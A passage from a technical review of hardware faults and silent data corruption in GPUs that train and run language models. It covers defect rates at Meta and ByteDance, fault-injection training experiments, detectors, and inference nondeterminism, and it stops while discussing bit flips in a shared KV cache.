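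The number of faulty devices may matter more than the number of incidents. In Meta's newer job, each bad server caused about five interruptions on average. All the incidents that Lei and colleagues detected came from permanent defects and recurred on the same GPUs. Removing a defective device therefore prevents a series of future incidents, which would not be true if cosmic rays had caused the errors.

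Meta's estimate of one silent fault per thousand devices implies about 16 defective GPUs among the 16,384 in the Llama 3 run, and about 32 in the newer job. Meta traced the newer job's numerical problems to seven servers. These counts need not conflict with the estimate, because engineers remove some bad chips before training starts and others almost never produce errors. But some defective devices may also have corrupted results without anyone noticing.

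### Memory failures in the same jobs

Memory causes far more interruptions than silent corruption does. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that HBM3 memory caused 17.2% of the unexpected interruptions in the Llama 3 run, or about 72 cases. In Meta's newer job, HBM3 was the most common cause, with 155 interruptions (22.9%).

Memory interruptions became less frequent, from one per 12,300 GPU-days in the Llama 3 run to about one per 15,200 in the newer job, again assuming eight GPUs per server. Their share grew, making memory the leading cause, mainly because other failures declined more. Salpekar and colleagues write that faulty GPU computation used to be the leading cause and fell to fourth place after Meta began to isolate malfunctioning GPUs aggressively.

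These memory failures are less of a threat to a model's weights than one might expect from their number, because ECC normally turns an error it can't repair into a crash, and the job restarts from a checkpoint. A count of interruptions omits the errors that ECC corrected, and it can't include any that ECC corrected wrongly.

### ByteDance's defective GPUs

Zheng and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence so far of what a defective GPU does, which fleet counts reveal little about. Their evidence comes from the 23 GPUs that ByteDance collected from its training clusters. Thirteen had caused problems during live training, and the other ten failed a stress test in which engineers ran production workloads on them and checked the numerical results.

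ByteDance found that standard synthetic tests, which repeat artificial calculations such as large matrix multiplications, missed over 60% of defective GPUs. In one comparison, hardware diagnostic tools caught 30% and a popular stress test caught 20%. A program that searches for inputs especially likely to reveal faults caught the most, 37.5%.

Lei and colleagues, also at ByteDance, report that NVIDIA's diagnostic suite detects about 70% of defective GPUs. The two figures probably describe different sets of GPUs. The percentages that Zheng and colleagues give are consistent with a set of 40 GPUs, the number that SDCHunter, ByteDance's system for repeating suspicious training steps, had identified by then. Such a set may contain an unusually large share of faults that ordinary tests miss, because GPUs that fail those tests early are less likely to reach a training job.

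#### When the faults appeared

Engineers found 25% of the faults before the GPUs went into service, another 25% within the first two months and a further 10% within six months. The remaining 40% appeared around a year after deployment. The researchers blame wear, which the manufacturer's analysis suggests is a gradual change in the circuits' electrical resistance.

These dates show when someone first noticed a fault, which may be long after it began. A GPU that makes an error once in millions of calculations could be defective from the start and go unnoticed for a year. But Zheng and colleagues also found that the error rate of a defective GPU usually rises over time, sometimes until the GPU fails completely, so the defects themselves usually change.

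#### What triggers them

The defects rarely affected everything a GPU does. Four of the 23 GPUs first went wrong in ordinary matrix multiplication, four in a calculation in the expert layers of a mixture-of-experts model, and three in attention, the part of a language model that relates the words of a text to each other. The others first went wrong in six more types of operation, including some as simple as taking an average.

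Zheng and colleagues then tested different number formats on the four GPUs that had failed in matrix multiplication. NVIDIA's tensor cores use TF32, a shortened version of the 32-bit format.

| GPU | 32-bit floating point | 64-bit floating point | bfloat16 and 16-bit floating point | TF32 | 8-bit integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 2 | wrong | wrong | correct | wrong | wrong |
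| 3 | correct | wrong | correct | correct | correct |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | correct | wrong | wrong |

All four GPUs computed correctly in bfloat16, the format that language models typically use for most of their training arithmetic, so they would have passed a test limited to bfloat16 multiplications. The researchers suggest that the 32-bit and 64-bit units fail more often because they are larger and contain more transistors. This is plausible, but four GPUs are too few to establish it.

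Whether a defective GPU gives a wrong result can also depend on the input values. In experiments with 32-bit multiplication on three such GPUs, two gave wrong results across the whole range of inputs and the third only within certain bands of values. Lei and colleagues found that scaling the input matrices up or down could make errors appear or disappear on another defective GPU. Input values keep changing with the training data, so a GPU can work correctly for weeks before an input triggers its defect.

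The errors varied widely in size. One GPU's results were off by less than a thousandth, too little to affect later calculations much, while another's errors were on the order of 10,000 at their largest. One GPU got every 64-bit multiplication wrong and took 50 times as long as normal, a slowdown that an operator could have noticed.

Most of the defects left no such sign. Zheng and colleagues compared the defective GPUs with healthy ones and found that temperature limits, clock frequencies, hardware error reports, performance counters and ECC error counts were all of little help in telling them apart. The only way to find the faults was to check whether the GPUs' results were correct.

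#### How often a defective GPU goes wrong

The researchers measured how often each suspect GPU failed by repeating the workload that had first raised suspicion, with the same inputs, and counting the wrong outputs. The worst GPUs failed every time, while the best failed once in 100 million repetitions. At one repetition per second, a GPU with that lowest rate would take more than three years on average to produce an error, so a test of a few hours could not reliably find the fault.

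Lei and colleagues describe a similar GPU. They ran a small open-source training program on it 50 times with identical settings, and only one run diverged from the others. They traced the fault to a matrix multiplication, which they repeated 920,000 times. The correct result was about −8.6 × 10²⁰, but the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. The same defect could therefore trigger an immediate alarm or pass unnoticed.

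Rare faults also take the most computing time to trace. Zheng and colleagues estimate that if a fault shows up in the loss curve in 1% of repetitions, finding the faulty GPU through repeated runs, previously the standard method, takes 2.9% of the computing time of a full training run. If the fault shows up in only 0.01% of repetitions, finding the GPU takes nearly as much computing time as three full training runs. At that rate, training would go through about 10,000 steps between visible errors and save ten or more checkpoints that the fault may have affected.

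### A misleading crash

Two incidents at ByteDance show why engineers often suspect the software first. One occurred while the company was training a mixture-of-experts model. The training program counts how many tokens each expert will receive, so that it can divide the data into pieces of the right size. It separately builds a table of which tokens go where.

A faulty GPU corrupted one of these steps, so the sizes no longer matched. The program did not crash until a few operations later, when it tried to divide the data, and the error message pointed to a line of code that was correct.

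Zheng and colleagues give a second example of the same kind. A language model identifies each token by a number, which the program uses to look up the token in a table. To keep the number within the table, the program divides it by the table's size and keeps the remainder. The remainder should always be smaller than the table's size, but the defective GPU returned one that was too large. The next lookup went past the end of the table, and the program crashed.

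Crashes like these waste time, but they protect the model because the job restarts from an earlier checkpoint. If the wrong count had been a possible one, or the wrong token number had still fallen within the table, the job would not have crashed and the model would have processed the wrong data.

### Loss spikes that would not repeat

The other incident was a loss spike, a sudden rise in the error that training is meant to reduce. Engineers restarted training from the same checkpoint on the same cluster and saw a similar spike. The third and fourth runs were normal. Six of the ten runs had spikes, and the later spikes occurred at completely different steps from the earlier ones.

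A bug in the code would normally cause problems at the same point each time, so the engineers began to suspect the hardware. They stopped training, took the affected machines offline and confirmed that one of the GPUs was defective.

Only the test of the GPU itself showed that the hardware was at fault, because a software instability could also have appeared at irregular steps. Large training runs are not exactly repeatable even on healthy machines. Adding floating-point numbers in a different order gives slightly different results, and the order can change with the state of the network connecting the machines. These small differences can then grow and change the step at which an instability appears.

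Engineers can notice a loss spike, but the researchers estimate that monitoring the loss and the size of the gradients would have revealed only 25% of the GPUs that ByteDance confirmed as defective. This estimate excludes any defective GPUs that nobody has found yet.

### What the counts leave out

Operators count different things. Google reported bad cores per machine, Alibaba reported faulty processors, Meta reported interruptions, and ByteDance reported both incidents and GPUs. A defective GPU that causes ten interruptions would add ten to a count of interruptions but only one to a count of defective GPUs. If engineers removed it before training, it would not appear in the count of interruptions.

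Careless comparisons can greatly overstate how common silent data corruption is. Zheng and colleagues cite 6,096 "implicit errors" at ByteDance in three months alongside Google's and Meta's figures for silent corruption. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* attributes 5,948 implicit and 38,236 explicit failures to a job on 9,600 GPUs. That job would have failed about every three minutes, yet it reportedly spent 97% of its time on useful training, so the failures must come from many jobs. Most of the implicit errors must also have had causes other than silent corruption, since ByteDance's direct search confirmed only 18 incidents in about 1.5 million GPU-days.

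The number of undetected errors is harder to estimate. Operators can measure how many known defective GPUs a test misses, as ByteDance did, but they can't count defects that no method has caught. The published rates are therefore best read as minimums for each company's hardware and screening.

Fleet records provide no direct evidence about the models that companies release. In Meta's training job with two trillion weights, engineers noticed the 32 corrupted ones because their values became absurdly large. If the same weights had changed by a few percent, the next checkpoint would have included the altered values, and further training might have corrected the change or built on it. Finding out which would require training the same model twice, with and without the fault, which is affordable only for much smaller models.

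## Training experiments on defective and simulated faulty chips

Several groups have each trained a model both with and without hardware faults, to test whether errors during training persist in the final weights and whether they make the finished model worse. These models were much smaller than the largest commercial ones.

### From one wrong product to every copy of the model

A large training run keeps many copies of the model, each on its own group of chips, and gives each copy different training examples. Each copy computes its outputs and the loss in the forward pass, then works back from the loss through the layers in the backward pass to compute a gradient for every weight.

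A wrong product in the forward pass changes a sum that later layers use, so it can alter many of the gradients. In the backward pass, the effect depends on what the product is used for. An error in a product that contributes to a single weight's gradient affects only that weight, but an error in one that carries information back to the preceding layer can spread to the gradients of all earlier layers.

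The copies then average their gradients. Suppose there are 1,000 copies and the correct gradient for some weight is 0.00001 on each. If one copy computes 0.00002 instead, the average rises by only 0.1%. If it computes 10, the average becomes about 0.01, which is 1,000 times too large. If it computes "not a number", the average also becomes "not a number". Every copy receives the same average and uses it to update its weights.

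Before applying the gradients, the training program usually limits their overall size, measured by the gradient norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). If the norm exceeds a limit, often 1, the program shrinks all gradients in proportion. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, describe how a gradient can be so large that its square exceeds the largest number the format can hold, which makes the norm infinite. Dividing by infinity sets every gradient to zero, so a fault in one chip can erase the gradients from all the others for that step.

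The optimizer then turns gradients into changes to the weights. Most developers of language models use a version of Adam, which keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient g and one of its square. With common settings, and leaving out minor terms, each step computes

m = 0.9 × previous m + 0.1 × g

v = 0.999 × previous v + 0.001 × g²

change in weight = −(learning rate) × m ÷ √v.

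If g is suddenly 1,000 times its usual size, m becomes about 0.1 × g and √v about 0.032 × g. The weight moves by about 3.2 times the learning rate in that step, and it would move no further if the error were a million times larger. But m shrinks by only a tenth per step, so the weight keeps moving in the wrong direction, by about 32 times the learning rate in total. At a learning rate of 0.0002, that is about 0.006, almost a third of a typical weight of 0.02. √v is also about 32 times too large at first, so correct gradients barely move the weight. It takes about 1,400 steps for √v to halve.

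Adam therefore limits the damage to any one weight, which makes errors that spread to many weights the more dangerous kind.

An error can also occur after the averaging, when one machine updates its own copy of the weights. The copies then differ, and developers can detect this by comparing their checksums, as the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes for a real training run. This comparison can't reveal an error that entered before the averaging, because such an error changes all copies in the same way.

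### Fifteen defective machines

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues from Amazon and Harvard trained language models on defective hardware. They had access to 15 servers that a cloud provider had withdrawn after they failed tests for silent corruption. Some of the servers had passed the tests at first and began to fail after customers had used them for training.

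The researchers paired each unhealthy node with a healthy one and trained the same model on both, with the same data in the same order. Their software fixed the order of every instruction, so all healthy nodes produced the same bits and any difference had to come from the hardware.

Errors build up during training, which makes it hard to see what a single one does. Ma and colleagues therefore ran the experiment at three levels:

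- For single computations, they compared the two nodes after every attention and feed-forward block, the two main parts of each layer. They then overwrote the unhealthy node's results with the correct ones, so that the next block started from correct inputs.
- For single training steps, they let errors build up within the step and compared the gradients. They then copied the healthy node's weights to the unhealthy node.
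- For a whole training period, they corrected nothing.

Twelve of the 15 nodes made errors in single computations. On the worst node, nearly 3% of the values from the attention blocks in the forward pass were wrong, while another node got about one value in 100 trillion wrong in one type of computation and none in the others. The errors tended to occur in bursts. Some wrong values were off by more than 1,000 times the correct value, and on one node the average relative error reached nearly ten trillion. These relative figures exaggerate the size of the errors, because even a small error is enormous relative to a correct value close to zero.

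The effect on the gradients was much smaller. The researchers divided the norm of the error by the norm of the correct gradients at each step and took the highest ratio for each node. These ratios ranged from practically zero to 5.1%, with a median of 0.8%. In a large cluster, averaging the gradients with those from healthy copies would reduce the error further.

Checking the nodes also changed how often they failed. One node rarely made errors when Ma and colleagues compared every block, but its gradients were wrong at every step when they compared only once per step. The comparisons slow the chips down, and the researchers think chips make fewer errors under lighter load, so the error counts for single computations are probably too low.

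In the pretraining experiment without corrections, the researchers trained an 8-billion-weight model with Llama 3's design for 2,500 steps. The loss on every unhealthy node matched the loss on the healthy one, but the weights drifted away from the healthy node's weights. On one unhealthy node, this drift began only after step 450.

The weights drifted at similar speeds on most nodes, although some nodes made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that an error only starts the drift and that training then amplifies it. Tiny rounding differences on healthy machines should have much the same effect, so the drift shows that errors change the finished weights but does not show that the changes are harmful.

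### Fine-tuning on the same machines

To find out whether the models got worse, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a public language model, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further for a particular task. As a control, they repeated the fine-tuning on healthy hardware with the examples in a different order.

The table leaves out two runs that scored zero, one each on CosmosQA and RACE. The last two columns give the share of answers that differed from the healthy model's.

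| Task | Accuracy, healthy node | Accuracy, different order | Accuracy, unhealthy nodes | Answers changed by order | Answers changed by faults, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosmosQA | 90.8% | 89.5% | 89.7–90.8% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| MathQA | 37.2% | 38.8% | 34.5–38.6% | 56.8% | 42.2% |
| ScienceQA | 84.2% | 87.9% | 84.2–88.3% | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| OpenbookQA | 83.8% | 86.3% | 83.4–87.1% | 18.7% | 17.4% |
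| BoolQ | 90.1% | 90.3% | 89.9–90.8% | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| RACE | 87.5% | 87.6% | 87.1–88.1% | 10.0% | 7.0% |

Of the 90 runs on unhealthy nodes, 28 produced a model that gave exactly the same answers as the one trained on a healthy node. Another 60 produced models that answered some questions differently but were about equally accurate. On five of the tasks, faults changed no more answers than training on the examples in a different order did. Ma and colleagues state this as a general result, but on ScienceQA six nodes changed more answers than the different order did. This could be chance, because the researchers tried only one other order.

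Both runs that scored zero were on the same machine, Node 6. On CosmosQA, the node's loss spiked near the end of fine-tuning, too late for the model to recover. Two other nodes also had loss spikes on this task, but earlier, and their models turned out normal.

Node 6 had not seemed especially dangerous in the earlier measurements. Its gradients were off by at most 0.4% in pretraining, while the node with the 5.1% error produced normal models on all six tasks. A machine's errors in one training job are therefore a poor guide to the damage it will do in another. A model that scores zero would at least fail any test before release.

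### Settings that make errors harmful

Three of the four researchers, all at Amazon, later examined how training settings affect the damage. They used 12 unhealthy nodes and mostly trained models from scratch for 5,000 steps.

With a learning rate of 0.0005, the final loss on every node was at most 0.2% higher than on healthy hardware. With a learning rate ten times as high, five nodes ended more than 0.5% worse, and training broke down completely on one node. But on healthy hardware, the higher rate gave a lower loss, 2.61 instead of 2.67. A developer who chooses settings by their results on healthy hardware may therefore pick ones that tolerate faults poorly.

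A longer memory in the optimizer had a similar effect. When the researchers raised the factor in the formula for v from 0.95 to 0.999, the loss on the worst node went from 0.2% to 3.1% above that of the healthy one. They attribute this to less stable training, which also occurred on healthy hardware. The formula suggests another reason, since a sudden huge gradient at first moves a weight by 3.2 times the learning rate when the factor is 0.999, compared with 0.45 times when it is 0.95.

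Faults also did more harm early in training. When the researchers started from a healthy checkpoint saved at step 2,000 and kept the high learning rate, no node ended more than 0.05% worse. But with a different combination of settings, five nodes did noticeably worse even when they started from a later healthy checkpoint.

Whether a fault showed up also depended on the size of the model. One node trained two smaller models without trouble but produced "not a number" values when training a model with wider layers. Training broke down after about 1,500 steps, even with the affected steps skipped. Wider layers may put more load on a chip or use parts of it that narrower ones leave idle. If so, experiments with small models will miss some faults that affect large ones.

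### Bit flips during training

Defective machines are rare, and researchers can't choose where their errors occur. Altenbernd and colleagues at TU Berlin instead caused errors on a healthy GPU. Their program flipped a bit in one of the input numbers just before a matrix multiplication instruction ran and restored it just after, so only the calculation was wrong.

They first trained a model with 60 million weights for 1,000 steps, with faults in about one step in ten. Flips in the mantissa or the sign had no measurable effect on the final loss, but flips in the exponent often did. Nearly all the damage came from faults in the backward pass, which raised the gradient norm from about 2 to as much as 10¹⁹, or to infinity. Faults in the forward pass sometimes made the loss spike for one step. In a more detailed series with exponent and sign flips, the final weights always differed from those of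 the fault-free run, even when the loss did not.

The damage depended strongly on how often faults occurred. For one harmful type of flip, the final loss was 7.38 with faults in every step, 4.77 with faults in one step in ten and 4.33 with one in a hundred. With one in a thousand it was 4.30, the same as without faults.

A brief fault can do lasting damage. *TrainSDC* (2026), another fault-injection study, distinguishes the largest change in the loss after a fault from the change that remains at the end of training. Some errors fade while others bias later updates, so the error with the largest immediate effect may not do the most harm.

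Altenbernd and colleagues also built a detector that watches how much the optimizer changes the weights. At each step, it computes the typical size of the change in each group of weights and takes the largest, called R. It raises an alarm if

ΔR > μ ÷ (0.05 × √ΔG),

where ΔR is the change in R since the previous step, μ is the average of ΔR during the first 1,000 steps, and ΔG is the rise in the gradient norm. If the norm rises by 100, a jump in R of twice the average is enough. If it rises by only 0.01, R has to jump by 200 times the average. After an alarm, the program discards the step and computes it again.

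The researchers tested the detector over 10,000 steps, with a fault about every 100 steps that lasted for one to five steps.

| Model | Loss without faults | Loss with faults | Loss with faults and detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million weights | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million weights | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion weights | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Without the detector, the faults set the models back 3,000 to 4,000 steps, or 30 to 40 steps per fault. The detector prevented this setback and slowed training by about 1% or less.

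These tests favoured the detector. The researchers placed the faults in the two operations where they did the most harm and switched them off while the program repeated a step, whereas a permanent defect could make the same error again. The fault rate was also far higher than in production. The detector does not flag errors that hardly affect the size of an update, so the weights can still drift undetected.

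### Permanent faults in thousands of training runs

In *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues at the University of Rochester, NVIDIA and Duke University studied defects that remain in a chip for the whole training run. They simulated defects in a detailed model of the H100's circuits and recorded over 6,000 patterns of wrong results that had escaped the chip's own checks. They then trained two versions of GPT-2, an early language model, on 16 real H100s and reproduced these patterns on one of them.

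They completed 7,664 training runs, with faults occurring at rates from one step in 1,000 to every step. The table shows the outcomes for the smaller model, which has 124 million weights. "Unchanged" means that the model's perplexity stayed within 1% of the fault-free value, which is about as much as fault-free runs differ from each other.

| Number format | Unchanged | Perplexity changed | Crashed |
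|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bfloat16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| 8-bit floating point | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Tyagi and colleagues rank 8-bit floating point as the most resilient format because the runs that finished had almost normal perplexity, but it also had the most crashes. That is a good trade-off for a developer who worries about unknowingly releasing a damaged model, since a crashed run produces no model to release.

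The paper attributes the higher crash rate of bfloat16 and 8-bit floating point to their narrower range. That can't be right for bfloat16, which has a far wider range than the standard 16-bit format. A more likely reason is that an exponent flip in bfloat16 can multiply a value by 2¹²⁸, which easily makes later calculations overflow to infinity.

When faults occurred in at most 1% of steps, perplexity was indistinguishable from that of fault-free runs. Damage appeared once the rate reached 5%. Even with a fault in every step, the median run in 16-bit floating point ended almost exactly at the normal perplexity of 28.5, but one run in twenty ended at 192 or higher. As on Amazon's machines, faults early in training did more harm than later ones.

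Some damaged runs had obvious loss spikes. Others ended with a higher loss but never produced infinity or "not a number", the usual warning signs. In others, the loss looked normal throughout while the weights moved steadily away from those of the healthy run.

Tyagi and colleagues tested whether such models were as good as healthy ones, using the larger version of GPT-2 and two sets of language tasks. Models whose loss had recovered or had always looked normal still scored somewhat lower than healthy models. This is the best evidence so far that errors in training can damage a model without raising its loss, but it is not strong, because scores like these also vary between healthy runs. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, changing only the order of the examples moved accuracy by up to 3.7 points.

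Errors in the forward pass and in the information passed back between layers crashed up to about 60% of runs, while errors in the weights' own gradients did little harm. Tyagi and colleagues explain this partly by averaging, which divides an error in a weight's gradient by the number of GPUs. But the other errors also reach the weights only through averaged gradients, so their greater harm more likely comes from spreading to many weights first.

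The TU Berlin experiments found the forward pass much more robust. Each simulated fault flipped one bit in one input to a multiplication, whereas the fault patterns from the H100 could corrupt a whole block of results at once. Whether the forward pass tolerates faults in practice seems to depend on which kind of fault is more realistic.

### What realistic errors look like

Tung and colleagues give the most detailed answer. They simulated a GPU's logic gates running 63 small test programs, which took more than three million hours of simulator time, and found that half of all wrong values were zeros. Several of them also worked on *LLM-PRISM*.

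Fewer than 40% of the wrong values had only one flipped bit, not counting zeros, infinities and "not a number". On ordinary processors, Alibaba had found that 72 to 98% did. In floating-point numbers, the flips were most common in the lowest bits of the mantissa and rarest in the exponent. The wrong values also appeared at regular intervals in memory, such as every 4, 8 or 16 positions, probably because a GPU computes many values in parallel and one faulty part serves several of them.

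A fault in the control logic often corrupted 20 to 75% of the results from its section of the chip, mostly leaving zeros in their place. Faults in the arithmetic units usually corrupted fewer values and were more likely to produce infinities or "not a number" (NaN) values.

The TU Berlin experiments probably overstate the harm of an average bit flip, because they concentrated on exponent bits, which real faults rarely hit, and found no measurable harm from flips in the mantissa. However, they did not include faults that set large blocks of results to zero. *LLM-PRISM* is closer to real hardware, but it gives single-bit flips more weight than multi-bit patterns, even though Tung and colleagues found that single-bit flips are a minority.

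The simulation by Tung and colleagues covers only permanent faults, but many of ByteDance's defective GPUs malfunctioned only occasionally.

### Losses and scores, but no measure of behaviour

The 15 defective machines produce errors from real hardware, but they can't represent every kind of defect. Simulation can produce thousands of faults, but nobody knows how closely their mix matches the defects in a data centre.

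| Study | Source of faults | Models | Measures of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 15 defective nodes | 7 to 8 billion weights | Loss, six question sets |
| Altenbernd and colleagues | Chosen bit flips on a healthy GPU | 60 million to 1.3 billion weights | Loss |
| Tyagi and colleagues | Simulated permanent defects | 124 and 355 million weights | Perplexity, two sets of language tasks |

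The largest of these models has less than a hundredth as many weights as Meta's two-trillion-weight model. Ma and colleagues trained each model entirely on one defective node, and Altenbernd and colleagues used a single GPU. Only Tyagi and colleagues mixed a faulty GPU with healthy ones, and they used just 15 healthy GPUs, while commercial runs use thousands. More copies of the model on healthy GPUs would dilute a finite error, but they would not stop an infinity or "not a number".

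None of these studies measured behaviour such as honesty or the refusal of dangerous requests. An unchanged score doesn't show that such behaviour stayed the same, because many answers can change without affecting the score. The model fine-tuned on one defective node answered 21.5% of the ScienceQA questions differently from the healthy model, but their accuracy differed by only about one point. To find out whether refusals change in the same way, researchers would have to repeat a model's safety training on defective hardware and compare the result with several runs on healthy hardware that differ only in the order of their training examples.

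## Hardware faults while a model answers users

During training, the loss is computed at every step, so a sufficiently harmful fault shows up as a spike. The operator of a model that is answering users can't compute a loss in the same way, because there are no reference answers to their questions. A wrong answer caused by a faulty chip can also look just like the ordinary mistakes language models make.

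Most services also choose words partly at random. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the program uses those probabilities to draw one token. A setting called temperature controls how much chance matters. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most likely token, so the same question should get the same answer, but in practice the answers often differ even on healthy hardware.

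### Why healthy servers disagree

As in training, the order in which a computer adds numbers slightly changes the rounded result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, which has no numbers between 1 and about 1.008. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to about 1.008. But if it first adds 0.0016 to 1, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that also gives 1.

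The order of the additions depends on how busy the server is, because it processes several users' requests together in a batch. Each unit of the GPU can compute whole sums by itself when the batch is large, but when it is small, the program splits each sum among several units to keep them all busy, which changes the order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, identifies this effect of batch size as the main reason identical requests get different answers. The GPU itself produced exactly the same bits each time when the company repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data.

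Thinking Machines Lab then asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With new GPU programs that kept the order of additions fixed, all 1,000 answers were the same. These programs were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 answers in a speed test on a smaller model.

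A model's accuracy can also depend on the hardware it runs on. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 in 12 settings, which combined two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. Some were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. For one of these, with 7 billion weights in bfloat16, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the settings. The abstract's figure of "up to 9% variation" understates the spread, because with a standard deviation of that size, the best and worst of 12 settings must be at least 17 points apart. On a larger set of mathematics problems, the standard deviation was only about one point. When the researchers switched to 32-bit arithmetic, the variation on the competition problems disappeared.

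A tiny rounding difference can change an answer because two tokens are often almost equally likely. In one case, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one setting, but in another setting "have" was more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%. Each later token depends on the text before it, so the two answers diverge from that point on. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the reasoning models diverged within about 100 tokens on practically every problem. The paper also notes that keeping the order of additions constant, as Thinking Machines Lab did, still leaves differences between GPU architectures.

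An operator therefore can't conclude that a server is faulty because its answer differs from another server's.

### How often one flip changes an answer

Researchers measure the effect of a fault separately from this variation by holding everything else fixed and changing one bit. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, tested three language models with roughly 4 to 9 billion weights on 13 sets of tasks. In each trial they flipped one random bit, either in a weight or in the result of a calculation, at a chosen stage of the answer: reading the prompt, producing the first token, or adding later tokens one at a time.

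The table gives the average accuracy of the three models when the flip hit the result of a calculation.

| Task | No fault | Flip while reading the prompt | Flip at the first token | Flip at a later token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 83.7% | 82.8% | 79.5% | 83.7% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 61.2% | 60.4% | 60.0% | 60.5% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 42.4% | 40.2% | 38.5% | 42.0% |

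Flips after the first token have no effect on the answers to the yes/no questions because that token already contains the answer. A flip while the model generates the first token hits the numbers that directly decide that token. A flip while the model reads a long prompt usually hits the calculation for just one of many tokens.

These figures cover only answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The method changes only the numbers inside the network, so it cannot show how often a fault crashes the program. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead flipped bits in the registers of an A100 GPU while it ran six small models with 124 million to 3.2 billion weights. A register may hold part of a calculation or the memory address of the program's next data.

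In 18,000 runs with one bit flip each, Chai and colleagues found that the flip disturbed 21.7% of runs on average. Nearly all the disturbed runs ended in a crash or another detected error, and over 90% of the detected errors had causes such as invalid addresses or invalid instructions. The researchers found 200 silent errors, in about 1.1% of runs, even though they counted any change to a single token as an error. Wrong numbers caused 89% of the silent errors, and wrong but valid addresses caused the other 11%.

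Crashes outnumbered silent errors by nearly 20 to one, but that ratio applies to a single momentary flip. When Tung and colleagues simulated permanent defects, they found almost as many silently wrong results as hangs and detected errors. Part of the difference is that they judged the output of small test programs, whereas a language model can still choose the same token despite many small errors. But a permanent defect can also corrupt many values at once, and it may do so again for the next user.

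### Which bits and layers matter

Both studies found that models are especially vulnerable to flips in the top exponent bit, as did the experiments on stored weights. In two of the three model families that Chai and colleagues tested, flipping this bit in a 32-bit register caused a silent error in almost a quarter of runs, while flips in the lower bits did so in less than 1% of runs.

Huang and colleagues used the standard 16-bit format. When they flipped the top exponent bit while Microsoft's Phi model processed the prompt, the model scored 62.8% on the yes/no questions, 21 points below normal. A random flip hits this bit one time in 16, so flips in this bit alone should lower the average score by about 1.3 points. Random flips at that stage did lower it by 1.3 points, which suggests that flips in the other 15 bits do almost no harm to accuracy.

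As in the TU Berlin training experiments, simulating faults as single bit flips probably overstates the damage from flipped exponent bits and misses the blocks of zeros that permanent defects often cause.

The studies disagree about which layers are most vulnerable. Huang and colleagues report that flips in most layers barely change accuracy, but flips in the last three or four lower it because few calculations remain to correct an error. The drop is small. On science questions, Phi scored 81.3 to 82.2% with flips in its first 29 layers and 80.2 to 80.4% with flips in the last three. Chai and colleagues found an error rate of nearly 30% for flips in the first layer of a Llama model with 3 billion weights, far above the rates for its later layers, and peaks in the middle layers of other models. They spread 5,000 flips per model over all its layers, and many had no effect, so some peaks may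 be due to chance.

Neither result gives an operator a reliable list of layers to protect. The clearest finding is that the output layer, which turns the network's last numbers into a score for every possible token, was the most vulnerable part in all six models. In the smallest Qwen model, more than 18% of the errors that reached this layer changed the output, compared with less than about 2% for the steps that rescale numbers between layers.

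*ReaLM* (2025), another fault-injection study of language models, leaves out memory faults because it assumes ECC handles them, and permanent faults because it assumes they are fairly easy to detect. ByteDance's difficulty in finding its defective GPUs contradicts the second assumption.

### Errors in long answers

A language model generates each token from the ones before it, so one wrong token can cause errors in the rest of the answer. Huang and colleagues flipped bits at steps from the second to the 64th token and found that the model was less likely to recover from early errors. They then injected 100 faults at every fourth token of one mathematics problem. At most positions the model still got nearly every answer right, but at two of them accuracy fell by up to 10%. The researchers suspect that these tokens carry a number or a logical step that the rest of the solution depends on.

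Models can also recover from bit flips. In tests by Chai and colleagues, some still solved a school mathematics problem in about 60% of runs with eight bit flips.

It is unclear how this carries over to reasoning models, whose chains of thought can run to tens of thousands of tokens. The rounding experiments show that a minute change early on can alter the rest of such a model's reasoning, though the new reasoning may be just as good. A fault does harm if it puts a false statement into the chain and the model doesn't correct it. Neither fault-injection study followed errors through answers that long.

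Some symptoms would be easier to spot than a wrong number. Huang and colleagues saw one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek sometimes switch from English to Chinese after a fault.

### Flips in the shared cache

Besides the weights, a server keeps a large store of temporary numbers, called the KV cache, in GPU memory. For each token it processes, the model computes two lists of numbers, the key and the value, which attention uses to relate later tokens to that one. The server saves these lists in the cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token.

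Many requests begin with the same text, such as the operator's instructions to the model. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, computes the keys and values for this shared text once and reuses them across requests. It stores them in blocks, typically of 16 tokens each. A bit flip in a shared block doesn't change the weights, but it affects every request that uses the block until the server discards that block.

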